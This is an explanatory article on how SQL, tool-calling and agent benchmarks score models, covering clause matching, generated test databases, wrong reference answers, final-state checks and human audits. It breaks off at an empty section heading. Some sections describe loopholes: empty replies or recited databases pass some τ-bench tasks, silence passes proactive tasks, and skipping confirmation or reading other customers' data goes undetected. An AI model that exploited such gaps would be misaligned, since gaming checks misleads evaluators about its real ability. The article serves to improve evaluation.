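Spider, a text-to-SQL benchmark from 2018, originally compared the queries themselves. Its program split each query into clauses, such as the columns to return and the conditions on the rows, and passed the model's query if it had the same clauses as the reference query, in any order.

This method rejects correct queries that use different clauses. To find the latest date in a table, one query can sort the dates in descending order and take the first, while another can use the maximum function. Both return the same date unless the table is empty.

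In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) measured how often clause matching misjudged queries in 21 sets of model answers submitted to Spider. On average, it wrongly rejected 2.6% of a submission's queries and wrongly accepted 0.5%. For the worst-affected submission, it wrongly rejected 8.1%.

Those figures come from a corrected version of the program. The original had a bug that made it ignore the conditions for joining two tables, which distorted the rankings more than the method itself did. The original program's ranking of the submissions had a Kendall's τ of only 0.40 with the ranking from the more reliable test described below. With the bug fixed, τ was 0.91.

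### A wrong query that returns the right rows

Suppose a user asks for everyone aged 34 or over, and the database stores ages as whole numbers. The reference query is `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34`. The table below shows what three conditions return on two small databases.

| Condition | Alice 36, Ben 29 | Alice 36, Ben 29, Carla 34 |
|---|---|---|
| `age >= 34` (reference) | Alice | Alice, Carla |
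| `age > 34` | Alice | Alice |
| `age > 33` | Alice | Alice, Carla |

On the smaller database, all three queries pass. When Carla is added, `age > 34` fails, while `age > 33` is correct for any whole-number ages. Levenshtein similarity scores the wrong query higher because it is one edit away from the reference and the correct one is two edits away.

Such false passes were common on Spider. When Zhong, Yu and Klein compared results only on the benchmark's own databases, an average of 6.5% of a submission's queries passed although they were wrong, rising to 11.0% on the hardest questions. The comparison inflated every submission's score by a similar amount, so it still ranked the submissions well, with a τ of 0.98 overall and 0.82 on the hardest questions.

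In a more recent example from *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a model left out DISTINCT, the SQL keyword that removes duplicates, but its query passed because the database contained no duplicates. The study covers queries with AI operators, which have a language model carry out part of the query. Comparing results also produced many false failures for these queries, accepting only 36% of the correct ones on one database system and 25% on another, probably because the language model's answers vary between runs. The samples appear small, since the percentages fit 36 queries on the first system and 15 on the second.

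### Testing on many generated databases

To catch queries like `age > 34`, Zhong, Yu and Klein built a test suite of databases for each reference query.

1. A program makes slightly altered copies of the reference query. It might change `>=` to `>`, replace 34 with 33 or drop a condition. There were 94 altered copies per query on average.
2. The program generates 1,000 databases for each database structure and fills them with random values, along with values from the reference query and others close to them.
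3. It keeps a database only if the reference and an altered copy return different results on it, and no database already kept separates those two queries.
4. A model's query passes if it returns the same results as the reference on every database in the suite.

The suites averaged 42 databases per query. Running all the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. The researchers examined 100 queries that the suites had accepted and clause matching had rejected, and all 100 were correct.

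Random data can still miss rare cases. One Spider question asks how many dogs are younger than average. Changing "younger than" to "no older than" makes a difference only if a dog is exactly the average age, which random values seldom produce. The published comparison also followed Spider's rule of not checking constants, and tried the reference's values in the model's query. A query for people aged 43 or over would therefore have passed when the user asked for 34. Anyone who reuses the method for an agent should check the values too.

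Another limitation is that the program builds each suite without using the model's query. *SpotIt* (2025) instead searches for a database on which that query and the reference query return different results. If its verifier finds one, SpotIt runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. If it finds none, SpotIt widens the search up to a set limit.

### When the reference query is wrong

Running the queries on more databases cannot help if the reference query is wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, part of another widely used benchmark, and in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider. An AI agent flagged possible errors, and human SQL experts made the final decisions. The totals include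 ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

One Spider 2.0-Snow question asks for the weather within five kilometres of a given point. The reference query swaps latitude and longitude, so a model that puts them in the correct order fails.

The reference query for a BIRD question about the slowest lap in a race is wrong because it sorts lap times as text, which would put 11 minutes before 2 minutes. The original data did not expose the mistake, so the researchers added an 11-minute lap to make wrong queries return a different driver from correct ones.

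They then took 100 random BIRD questions, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 text-to-SQL agents on the original and corrected versions. The agent CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first. Contextual-SQL fell from first to seventh. Each question counts for one percentage point, so minor changes in rank mean little, but CHESS's gain is too large to dismiss.

Wrong references were only part of the cause. Of the 26 questions that CHESS newly got right, only the reference query was corrected for 12. The other 14 were also given a clearer question or better background information, which may have helped CHESS write a better query.

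Comparing results can also reward an agent for repeating the benchmark's mistakes. SFT CodeS-15B's score fell from 56% to 52%, and it lost two of its passes because it had left out DISTINCT in the same places as the reference queries.

### Function calls with the same response

The same comparison works for function calls that retrieve information. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses 43 functions from the travel site Booking.com in 1,000 tasks that need about five calls each. A later call often depends on an earlier response. For example, an agent must look up a city's ID before it can search for hotels there.

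A program pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls by the cosine similarity of their text. It treats a pair as equivalent if any of these tests succeeds:

- **Rule:** the two calls are identical.
- **Response:** the two calls return identical responses. `Search_Hotel(New_York)` matches `Search_Hotel(New_York, adults=1)`, because one adult is the default.
- **LLM judge:** GPT-4o decides that the parameters mean the same thing, such as "NY" and "New York".

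The response test avoids the false failures that default values caused in BFCL. But it has the same weakness as testing on a single database. If a town has no hotels with a pool and none with free wifi, a search for either returns an empty list, so the wrong search passes.

The agent then receives the recorded response to the matching reference call. A call with no match gets a fixed error message, even if Booking.com would have answered it. To make this less unfair, annotators removed overlapping functions and deleted alternatives from the recorded responses. A search for New York may return separate IDs for the centre, the airports and the attractions, but the benchmark keeps only one. This leaves a single valid path to score, but also removes a choice a real travel agent would have to make.

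GPT-4o got 80.6% of its calls right but completed only 60.5% of the tasks, since one wrong call can make a five-call task fail. Good calls did not guarantee a good final reply either. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o's replies scored 1.66 for completeness, while Qwen2.5-72B's scored 1.80, although Qwen completed only 40.1% of the tasks. GPT-4o assigned these scores, so bias towards its own replies is unlikely to explain Qwen's higher score.

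### NESTFUL: right answers by other routes

Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, score the calls and their final result separately. Their benchmark has more than 1,800 tasks with nested calls, in which one function's output becomes another's input. Most are mathematical word problems. In one, an artist wants to paint a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet, and the agent has to find the radius. The reference uses four calls:

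1. `square_area(3.4)` returns 11.56.
2. `divide` by 2 returns 5.78.
3. `divide` by π returns about 1.84.
4. `sqrt` returns about 1.3564.

An agent could instead multiply 2 by π, divide the poster's area by the product and take the square root. It would get the same radius, but only its call to `square_area` would match the reference exactly.

NESTFUL reports three scores. Partial match measures how many calls agree with the reference, including their parameters. Full match requires the whole sequence of calls to agree with the reference. The win rate is the share of tasks in which every call can run and the final answer is correct. The table shows the scores of four models from 2024, with either one or three worked examples in the prompt.

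| Model | Examples | Partial match | Full match | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Hammer2.0-7b | 3 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| xLAM-8x22b | 3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With three examples, GPT-4o reached the right answer without matching the reference sequence in at least 32% of tasks. Basu and colleagues attribute such differences between answer and sequence scores to valid alternative sequences of calls. Partial credit did not eliminate the difference, because an alternative sequence can share few calls with the reference.

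The results for xLAM-8x22b are harder to explain. If its calls fully matched the reference in 17% of tasks, running them should have produced the right answer in at least 17%, but its win rate was 6%. The matching program may not check something required to run the calls, such as the label that passes one call's output to the next. A win rate below the full-match rate is a reason to inspect the scoring program before drawing conclusions about the model.

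The win rate can also give credit for the wrong method. An agent that adds 2 and 2 to find the area of a square with sides of 2 gets the right answer by luck, but with sides of 3 the same method would give 6 instead of 9. Basu and colleagues also tested agents that see each result before choosing the next call, and the better ones sometimes did a function's work themselves instead of calling it. That is harmless if the user only wants the answer, but it is a false pass if the benchmark is meant to test function use.

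### API-Bank: one score for calls, another for replies

An agent that looks something up usually has to tell the user what it found. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 73 working functions and 314 conversations, scores the lookup and the reply differently. A call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the reference and returns the same result. Checking the changes is essential for functions that take actions, since a message to the wrong person can return the same "sent" as a message to the right one.

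For the reply, the benchmark uses ROUGE-L, a text similarity score based on the longest common subsequence of words.

| Model | Correct calls | ROUGE-L of replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.2% | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.2% | 0.427 |
| Lynx-7B | 39.6% | 0.379 |

GPT-4 made more correct calls than GPT-3.5-turbo but had a lower ROUGE-L. A model can be better at calling functions and still write worse replies, but ROUGE-L cannot distinguish a worse reply from one in different words. Lynx-7B almost equals GPT-4 on ROUGE-L with far fewer correct calls. The researchers fine-tuned it on API-Bank's training conversations, so it may have learned their phrasing, as the fine-tuned models in FingerTip 20K may have.

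The difference also depends on the task. GPT-4 led on both scores in the hardest conversations, where the agent has to plan several calls and search for the right functions. GPT-3.5-turbo's advantage on ROUGE-L came from the easier conversations.

### Banking requests: when running is not enough

In *RAG Strategies for Natural Language-Based SQL Query and REST API Call Generation*, Schlippe, Martin and Marketsmüller (2026) applied several scores to the same outputs. They had GPT-5 write 346 SQL queries and 285 REST API calls for a banking system made by the software company SAP. A REST API call is a request to a web service, with a method, such as POST for creating a record, an address called an endpoint, and usually some data.

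A program standardises the format before it checks for an exact match. Component match gives partial credit for each correct part. Mock execution success is the share of outputs that run on a stand-in for the real system. The stand-ins were an SQLite database for the queries and Postman mock servers, which imitate a web service, for the API calls. The researchers tested GPT-5 both without the system's documentation and with its five most relevant passages.

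| Output | Documentation | Exact match | Component match | Mock execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL query | None | 0% | 58.5% | 0% |
| SQL query | Database only | 14.5% | 78.3% | 72.0% |
| REST call | None | 0% | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| REST call | API only | 4.2% | 45.2% | 71.6% |

Without documentation, GPT-5 wrote SQL that was more than half right by component match, but none of it ran because the model lacked the table and column names. More than a quarter of its REST calls ran successfully, yet none used the correct endpoint. A mock server reports success if it can answer a request, even if it is the wrong request.

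Schlippe and colleagues warn that successful execution alone does not show that an output has the right meaning. With documentation, the true share of correct SQL queries probably lies between 14.5% and 72.0%, a range too wide to be of much use. Every reference query also ran on the mock database, so the researchers could have narrowed the range by comparing the rows returned by the generated and reference queries, provided the database held suitable data.

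The choice of score can also change which system looks better. When the documentation covered both databases and APIs, a method that searched it in several steps raised exact match on SQL queries from 11.6% to 15.3%. On REST calls, the same method reduced mock execution success from 75.8% to 50.5% but did not significantly change exact match.

Calls to real services can also run without errors and still lead to wrong answers. *AISE-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions about academic papers and their authors. With ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with calls, Gemini 3 Pro completed every call without an error in 99.3% of tasks, but its parameters agreed with the reference only 27.1% of the time and its answers scored 59.2% for correctness. DeepSeek-V3.2, using a different method, had the highest parameter accuracy (44.5%) but scored only 45.7% for correctness.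 Low parameter accuracy does not always mean a bad answer, because several paths can lead to the same answer and the reference contains only one.

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) explains why agents often fail to notice such mistakes. In one example, an agent looking for a hotel without a pool passes "-pool" as a preference. The function does not support exclusions, but the program finishes without an error. On a benchmark that checks the returned value, seven models averaged a success rate of 62%. The average rose to 74% when the models could run and revise their programs, and to 86% when a language model checked each program against the functions' documentation before it ran. But the check depends on accurate documentation. It made GPT-4o's results worse when the researchers replaced the documented parameter names with wrong ones.

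### Live services and their stand-ins

Running calls on live services creates practical problems. A hotel search returns different rooms and prices each day, and a provider can rename a function, charge for access or shut the service down. LeVine and colleagues add that many services limit how often a program can call them, and that a failed attempt may have changed something before it failed.

One partial solution is to run the reference call at the same time as the agent's call instead of using a stored answer. If a share price has changed since the benchmark came out, both calls return the new price. But if the service is offline, both return the same error, and a comparison that doesn't check for errors counts this as a match. The scoring program should therefore confirm that the reference call succeeded before comparing results.

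Most benchmarks use a stand-in instead. API-Bank's developers recorded the search results for every query in their test conversations and built them into the functions. This keeps scores repeatable, but the functions can't return results for a sensible query that wasn't recorded. NESTFUL avoids this problem by supplying working code for every function and fixing the random numbers that some functions use. This works well for arithmetic and text processing, but a benchmark can't include a working copy of every airline's booking system.

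Mock servers like those in the banking study can answer new requests, but they leave out many real-world sources of failure. Schlippe and colleagues list login requirements, network failures and the need to keep related transactions consistent. An agent that never logs in could therefore pass every test but fail on a real server that requires a login.

Comparing results becomes even harder once an agent is in use. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that the evaluator may have no access to the customer's database, and that new questions from users have no reference queries. Developers can write reference queries for a sample of those questions, but they need to check these as carefully as the agent's queries.

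## τ²-bench and AppWorld: checking the state an agent leaves

Comparing returned results works for requests for information, but many users want an agent to change something, such as returning an order or moving a flight. A benchmark can score these tasks with a final-state check, as in the alarm example. The agent can look things up in any order, take unnecessary steps or correct its own mistakes, and it still passes if the final data are correct.

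BFCL runs this kind of check after every turn, but its user follows a fixed script. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra, checks the data once, at the end of a conversation with a simulated customer who can answer the agent's questions.

### Scoring one return

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a language model play the customer. The agent can read and change a shop's or an airline's database through functions, and it must follow a written policy. In one retail task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The model playing Mei has instructions, which the agent cannot see, to choose whichever option saves more money and to ask how much each would save.

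The reference contains one change to the database, a call to `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and Mei's credit card. It also lists two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The scoring works like this:

1. A program compares the final database with the one that the reference call would produce. If they are identical, r_action is 1, otherwise 0.
2. It searches the agent's messages for the texts "54.04" and "41.64". If both occur, r_output is 1, otherwise 0.
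3. The reward is r_action × r_output, so the agent must pass both checks.

Because the scoring allows for different conversations, researchers can run the same task many times and measure consistency. Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 but a pass^4 of only 15/70, or 0.21. In the original retail tests, GPT-4o's score fell from about 61% for one attempt to about 25% for eight.

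### What τ²-bench added

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept the two original checks and added three more. Each task uses only some of them.

- **Database check:** the final database matches the reference.
- **Communication check:** the agent's messages contain the required information.
- **Status assertions:** particular conditions hold at the end, such as a working phone connection.
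- **Natural-language assertions:** the conversation fits a written description, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue".
- **Action matching:** every call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the conversation.

τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer operates a phone. In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent has to guide him through fixing both. The only assertion is that the phone's service status is "connected" at the end, so the order of the repairs doesn't matter.

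That assertion covers much less than a comparison of the whole database. The example account has another line with roaming switched off. If the agent unnecessarily switched on roaming for that line, the phone would still be connected and the task would pass.

Descriptions of τ²-bench's scoring differ. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines success in the airline and retail domains by the database and communication checks alone. The UK government's version, documented in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, also uses an LLM judge to assess goals in airline tasks and checks for required tool calls in telecom tasks. Comparing scores therefore requires knowing which implementation produced them.

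The simulated customer can also cause false failures. Barres and colleagues reviewed conversations by hand and found that the customer made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of those about airlines, 12% about retail and 6% about telecom. The rate is lower for telecom probably because the phone's functions limit what the customer can do or claim.

### The current version and its scores

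The latest version is τ³-Bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. It has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's download page for the benchmark, *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). The new domain is banking, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents.

| Domain | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74% | 81.6% |
| Airline | 56% | 62.5% |
| Telecom | 34% | 95.8% |

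The GPT-4.1 scores are from Barres and colleagues, and the GPT-5 scores are leaderboard results quoted in Inspect Evals. Both models were released in 2025. Telecom was the hardest of the three domains for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 nearly solved it. Airline scores barely changed.

The banking tasks were much harder when they came out. Sierra's release announcement, *τ³-Bench*, reports that the best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them. When the researchers gave the agent exactly the documents it needed, success rose only to 40%, so finding the right rule was not the only difficulty. Newer models probably do better.

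### AppWorld's tests

AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) applies final-state checks to everyday apps. The agent writes code that calls functions in simulated versions of nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. *ProST* (2025), which uses the benchmark, describes 750 tasks that need an average of 9.8 calls and about 50 lines of code. The normal test set has 168 of these tasks, and a harder set has 417, with apps that the training tasks do not use.

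AppWorld checks the final data against several assertions written for each task, rather than a single reference database, and the agent must satisfy all of them. Some assertions detect unwanted changes. If a user asks the agent to pay Ana back $20, for example, one assertion could require a new $20 payment to Ana and another could require that no other payment was added. An agent that pays Ana twice would pass the first and fail the second.

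Comparing whole databases catches every extra change, including those nobody anticipated, but it also rejects harmless ones, such as a saved draft. Hand-written assertions can allow the draft, but they catch only the damage someone thought to test for. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a state check include data the task should leave alone as well as data it should change.

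Neither approach penalises damage that the agent repairs before the end. CORE's harmful-call rate would count it, because that score examines each call.

### Passing by doing nothing

Some τ-bench tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks make up 38% of the original airline set and 6% of the retail set, and that an agent returning empty responses passes all of them. On the airline tasks, this agent scored higher than the GPT-4o agent, 38% to 35%.

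The check correctly requires the ticket to stay unchanged, but it wrongly gives an agent that never replied the same credit as one that understood the rule, explained it and refused. An agent could also score well on these tasks because it is bad at making changes.

Zhu and colleagues found a second loophole in the communication check. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text appears word for word in the database, so an agent that recites the entire database passes.

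The telecom tasks in τ²-bench are designed so that an agent that does nothing should fail. The benchmark's software builds each task by introducing faults, then confirms that the problem persists until every repair is complete.

Whether a silent agent can pass an airline or retail task depends on which checks the task uses. It fails if the task requires particular information or a judged goal such as explaining a refusal. It can still pass if the task uses only the database and communication checks and requires no text. According to *tau3 bench*, the manual for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit, τ³-Bench includes more than 75 corrected expected actions. Sierra writes that it tightened the scoring criteria, but its announcement does not give a score for an agent that does nothing. Running such an agent costs almost nothing and would show how often it still passes.

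### Right data, wrong behaviour

Even when a task requires a change, the final data omit much of what happened. The policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, help only that customer, and get an explicit "yes" before changing anything. The two original checks treat some possible attempts at Mei's task as follows:

| Agent's behaviour | Database check | Text check | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
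| Compares several products, confirms, returns the bottle and states both savings | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Does the same without asking for confirmation | Pass | Pass | No |
| Does the same but first reads another customer's profile | Pass | Pass | No |
| Returns the bottle but swaps the two savings | Pass | Pass | No |
| Returns the bottle and writes "54 dollars and 4 cents" | Pass | Fail | Yes, if the other saving is right |

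Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem with confirmation and say a reward of 1 may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success. A program would need to check the conversation as well as the database to catch this problem.

Reading private data is harder to detect because it doesn't change the final state. In τ²-bench's telecom example, looking up a customer by phone number returns the date of birth, home address and payment methods. An agent could read these details aloud to a stranger and still leave the database in the correct state. BFCL's response check wouldn't catch this, because it only detects required look-ups that the agent skipped. A benchmark would need to log what the agent read and have a list of what it was allowed to read.

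False statements can matter as much as wrong data. Under the retail policy, a refund for a cancelled order arrives immediately if the customer paid by gift card but takes five to seven business days if they paid by credit card. An agent that cancels a credit-card order and promises the money today has updated the order correctly but misled the customer. A search for required text would not catch this, and it can even accept a sentence that denies the required fact. An LLM judge could compare the agent's statements with the policy, but it would introduce errors of its own.

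### When more than one outcome is acceptable

A final-state check accepts any sequence of actions that leads to the reference state, but it may reject other acceptable end states. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card. If Mei had a gift card on file and no preference, either would be fine, but the reference includes only the credit card.

Yao and colleagues deal with this by making the customer's instructions so specific that only one outcome is possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and looked for ambiguity in every task the agent rarely or never completed. In one τ²-bench airline task, the customer specifies the exact flight, adjacent aisle and middle seats, a $500 limit, no insurance and payment with a single certificate. The instructions also say to leave the second passenger behind if the price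 is too high.

This makes the scoring reliable, but real customers are seldom so precise. It also excludes cases where a good agent would have to make a sensible choice or ask. The method depends on careful checking of the tasks, too. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* says that 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or description.

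AppWorld's assertions can handle open choices more easily because a test can require that the refund went to either permitted account. Designers still have to think of every acceptable outcome, and allowing more outcomes raises the risk of accepting a bad one.

### PARE-Bench: proposing, then acting

Unlike a customer-service agent, a proactive assistant has to work out whether the user wants something. ProactiveMobile scores the assistant's answer as a function sequence, without running it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole process with 143 tasks in simulated phone apps.

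A language model, GPT-5-mini, plays the phone's user. It must move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would, while the assistant watches. In a typical situation, the user has a half-finished shopping list and a roommate messages that the soap has run out. The assistant can read data from any app but must propose any change before making it. If the user accepts, the assistant makes the change with functions that can reach all the apps.

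A program then checks whether the final state meets the user's goal. Language models wrote the conditions for this check, and the researchers reviewed them. GPT-5-mini decides whether a proposal is acceptable and is instructed to reject vague or mistaken ones, so that part of the evaluation effectively relies on an LLM judge.

In the table, the proposal rate is the share of turns in which the assistant proposed something.

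| Assistant | Proposal rate | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Qwen 3 4B's proposals were accepted almost as often as Gemini 3 Flash's, but Qwen completed fewer than half as many tasks. A benchmark that scored only proposals would not have shown most of this difference. Nathani and colleagues conclude that smaller models have more trouble carrying out a task than finding one.

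The simulation also measures timing. When an email arrives, the user sees only a short notification, while the assistant sees the full text. If the assistant immediately proposes a meeting, the user may ignore the proposal and open the email first. This happened with 74.7% of Gemma's proposals and 17.8% of Claude's. Most of these proposals never got an answer because the simulation stopped after ten turns, so a longer test might give different acceptance rates.

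One experiment tested recovery from errors by making function calls fail at random. Claude still completed 40% to 45% of tasks when 40% of its calls failed. Llama's success rate fell from about 20% to 8%, although it was only 10% in the main results. A fixed function sequence cannot include this kind of recovery, because the right next call depends on which earlier call failed.

The results depend heavily on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 tasks, replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user cut acceptance of GPT-5's proposals from 70.7% to 34.7%. In task completion, Claude led Gemini 3 Flash by 45.5% to 35.0% with GPT-5-mini as the user, but trailed it by 36.5% to 44.5% with Qwen 3 4B, although Nathani and colleagues report that the order of the assistants stayed the same with different simulated users.

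Another weakness of the success measure is that it judges whether a goal was achieved by the combined actions of the user and the assistant. If the simulated user added the soap to the list, the final state would be right even if the assistant had contributed nothing.

### KnowU-Bench: acting on a live phone

PARE-Bench gives the assistant functions to call, whereas Chen, Lu and colleagues' *KnowU-Bench* (2026) requires the agent to tap, scroll and type in an emulated Android system. It has 42 tasks with explicit instructions, 86 personalised tasks with vague ones and 64 proactive tasks with none. The agent receives a log of the user's past behaviour, while GPT-4o plays the user from a detailed profile that the agent cannot see.

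Having an agent work through the screen exposes mistakes that a correct function call would hide. In one task, the user wanted one case of cola, which contains 24 drinks. The agent found the right product but pressed the quantity button 24 times and ran out of steps before reaching the checkout.

Programs check facts such as the recipient of a message, the contents of an order, an alarm setting or whether the agent went ahead after a refusal. An LLM judge rates matters of preference and style. When a 19-year-old student asks the agent to text his mother for money, for example, the judge looks for slang and emoji, and a formal message loses marks. The two results are combined as

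score = λ × program score + (1 − λ) × judge score

where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the task. It is 1 when a program can check everything. A task counts as a success only if the score exceeds 0.99. With λ at 0.5, a perfect program score and a judge score of 0.9 give 0.95, which is a failure. This strict threshold helps to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.80 on the hard personalised tasks but succeeded in only 44.2%.

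In a test on 26 attempts, the combined score was closer than the program's score alone to the average rating of four human experts. That supports using a judge here, though the sample is small.

The shopping and food delivery apps are local copies, and every task starts from a saved state of the phone. Live websites are less dependable because they can change. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

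The table gives success rates on the easy and hard halves of each type of task.

| Agent | Explicit | Personalised | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% / 70.8% | 44.2% / 44.2% | 84.4% / 53.1% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 100.0% / 62.5% | 32.6% / 27.9% | 62.5% / 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.4% / 66.7% | 34.9% / 20.9% | 50.0% / 38.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3% / 20.8% | 25.6% / 2.3% | 68.8% / 56.3% |
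| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.3% / 12.5% | 9.3% / 0.0% | 65.6% / 65.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B has the best score on hard proactive tasks, although it completed only 12.5% of the hard tasks with explicit instructions. Much of this is probably because a model can pass some proactive tasks by staying silent. Chen and colleagues report separate rates for acting when action is due, staying silent when it isn't, and stopping after a refusal. For Qwen3.5-397B, these rates are 31.8%, 73.7% and 75.0%, which fit 7 of 22, 28 of 38 and 3 of 4 tasks, adding up to all 64 tasks.

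Doing nothing therefore appears to be correct in about 38 of the proactive tasks. An agent that never acted would pass about 59% of all the proactive tasks, a higher rate than seven of the 11 models that Chen and colleagues tested. The problem would show up in the separate rates, because the agent would score 0% on tasks that required action.

By contrast, 60% of Claude's failures on proactive tasks were unwanted interventions, 20% were missed opportunities, and 15% were mistakes in operating the phone. In the remaining 5%, Claude continued after the user had refused. A static function sequence can represent the first two kinds of failure but not the last, because it has no later turn in which the user refuses.

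### Asking people instead of a simulated user

Both benchmarks rely on language models to decide what a user would accept. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 human experts judged 8,000 responses from ten models, giving each response one verdict. The experts saw what the agent knew, what it did and the result. They accepted 72.88% of responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, and 69.75% from Claude Opus 5.5.

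The experts could also accept silence when no help was warranted. Of the responses they rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far, which matches the pattern of Claude's failures on KnowU-Bench. The experts were giving opinions about invented people, so a real user might disagree.

A final-state check would need to reflect the same limits on what an agent may do. In an example from Pei and colleagues, an agent learns that a user has a trip coming up and lacks some of the supplies. This can justify reminding the user, but it doesn't give the agent permission to buy the supplies.

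## Human re-checking of four tool-calling benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* compared automatic verdicts with those of human experts on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. The verdicts differed on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, from Stanford University and the company behind Forethought, published the audit in July 2026.

Of the four benchmarks, BFCL and τ²-bench score mainly by fixed rules. The other two, LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, use LLM judges and test agents on large collections of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside software.

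The team ran Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench's retail tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three benchmarks. Three annotators read the request, the tool calls and their results, any changes to the data, and the final reply. They decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted and resolved disagreements through adjudication.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Tasks | Wrong verdicts | False failures | False passes |
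|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final data and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) | 8 | 3 |
| BFCL version 4 | Syntax and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge, using reference claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge, using generated criteria | 95 | 29 (30.5%) | Not reported | Not reported |

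On τ²-bench, correcting all 11 errors would raise Kimi's score by five tasks, or 4.5 points. On BFCL, the number of false failures among the 40 errors is missing, so MiniMax's true score could be up to 20 points higher or lower than the reported one.

The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three annotators read every task, they averaged less than four minutes each per task, which is short for a conversation with many calls. The team does not report how often the annotators disagreed. *Forethought* also reports 89 hours for its review of BFCL failures, so the two papers may partly describe the same work.

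### What caused the wrong verdicts

In one τ²-bench task, a traveller wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and reported $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations ($402 and $306). The scoring program failed the agent because its reply did not contain "1628", a total that included the reservations the traveller was cancelling. The reference answer was wrong, so a more flexible text comparison would not have helped. This task involves flights, although Vaghasiya and colleagues say they audited only retail tasks.

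In one of the false passes, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without processing the return. The benchmark's expected result was an unchanged database, so the agent passed, as an agent that did nothing could. Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain why no change was expected. If the shop's policy ruled out the return, the transfer may have been defensible.

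For BFCL, the team looked more closely at 50 multi-turn conversations. The checker had marked 25 as failures, 20 for a state mismatch and five for an empty response. Some mismatches were real failures, such as a missing action. Others came from punctuation, from data irrelevant to the task, or from ending the conversation before the agent could correct itself. The team does not say how many were of each kind. Others have found further faults in BFCL's checker.

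The LLM judges sometimes accepted unsupported claims of success or scored the final answer without checking the work behind it. LiveMCPBench's default software adds another source of error. In every run, one model call writes new criteria for each task and another grades the agent against them, so the same output can pass in one run and fail in another. The software uses the human-written steps for these tasks only if it fails to generate criteria.

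### How the choice of cases affects the error rate

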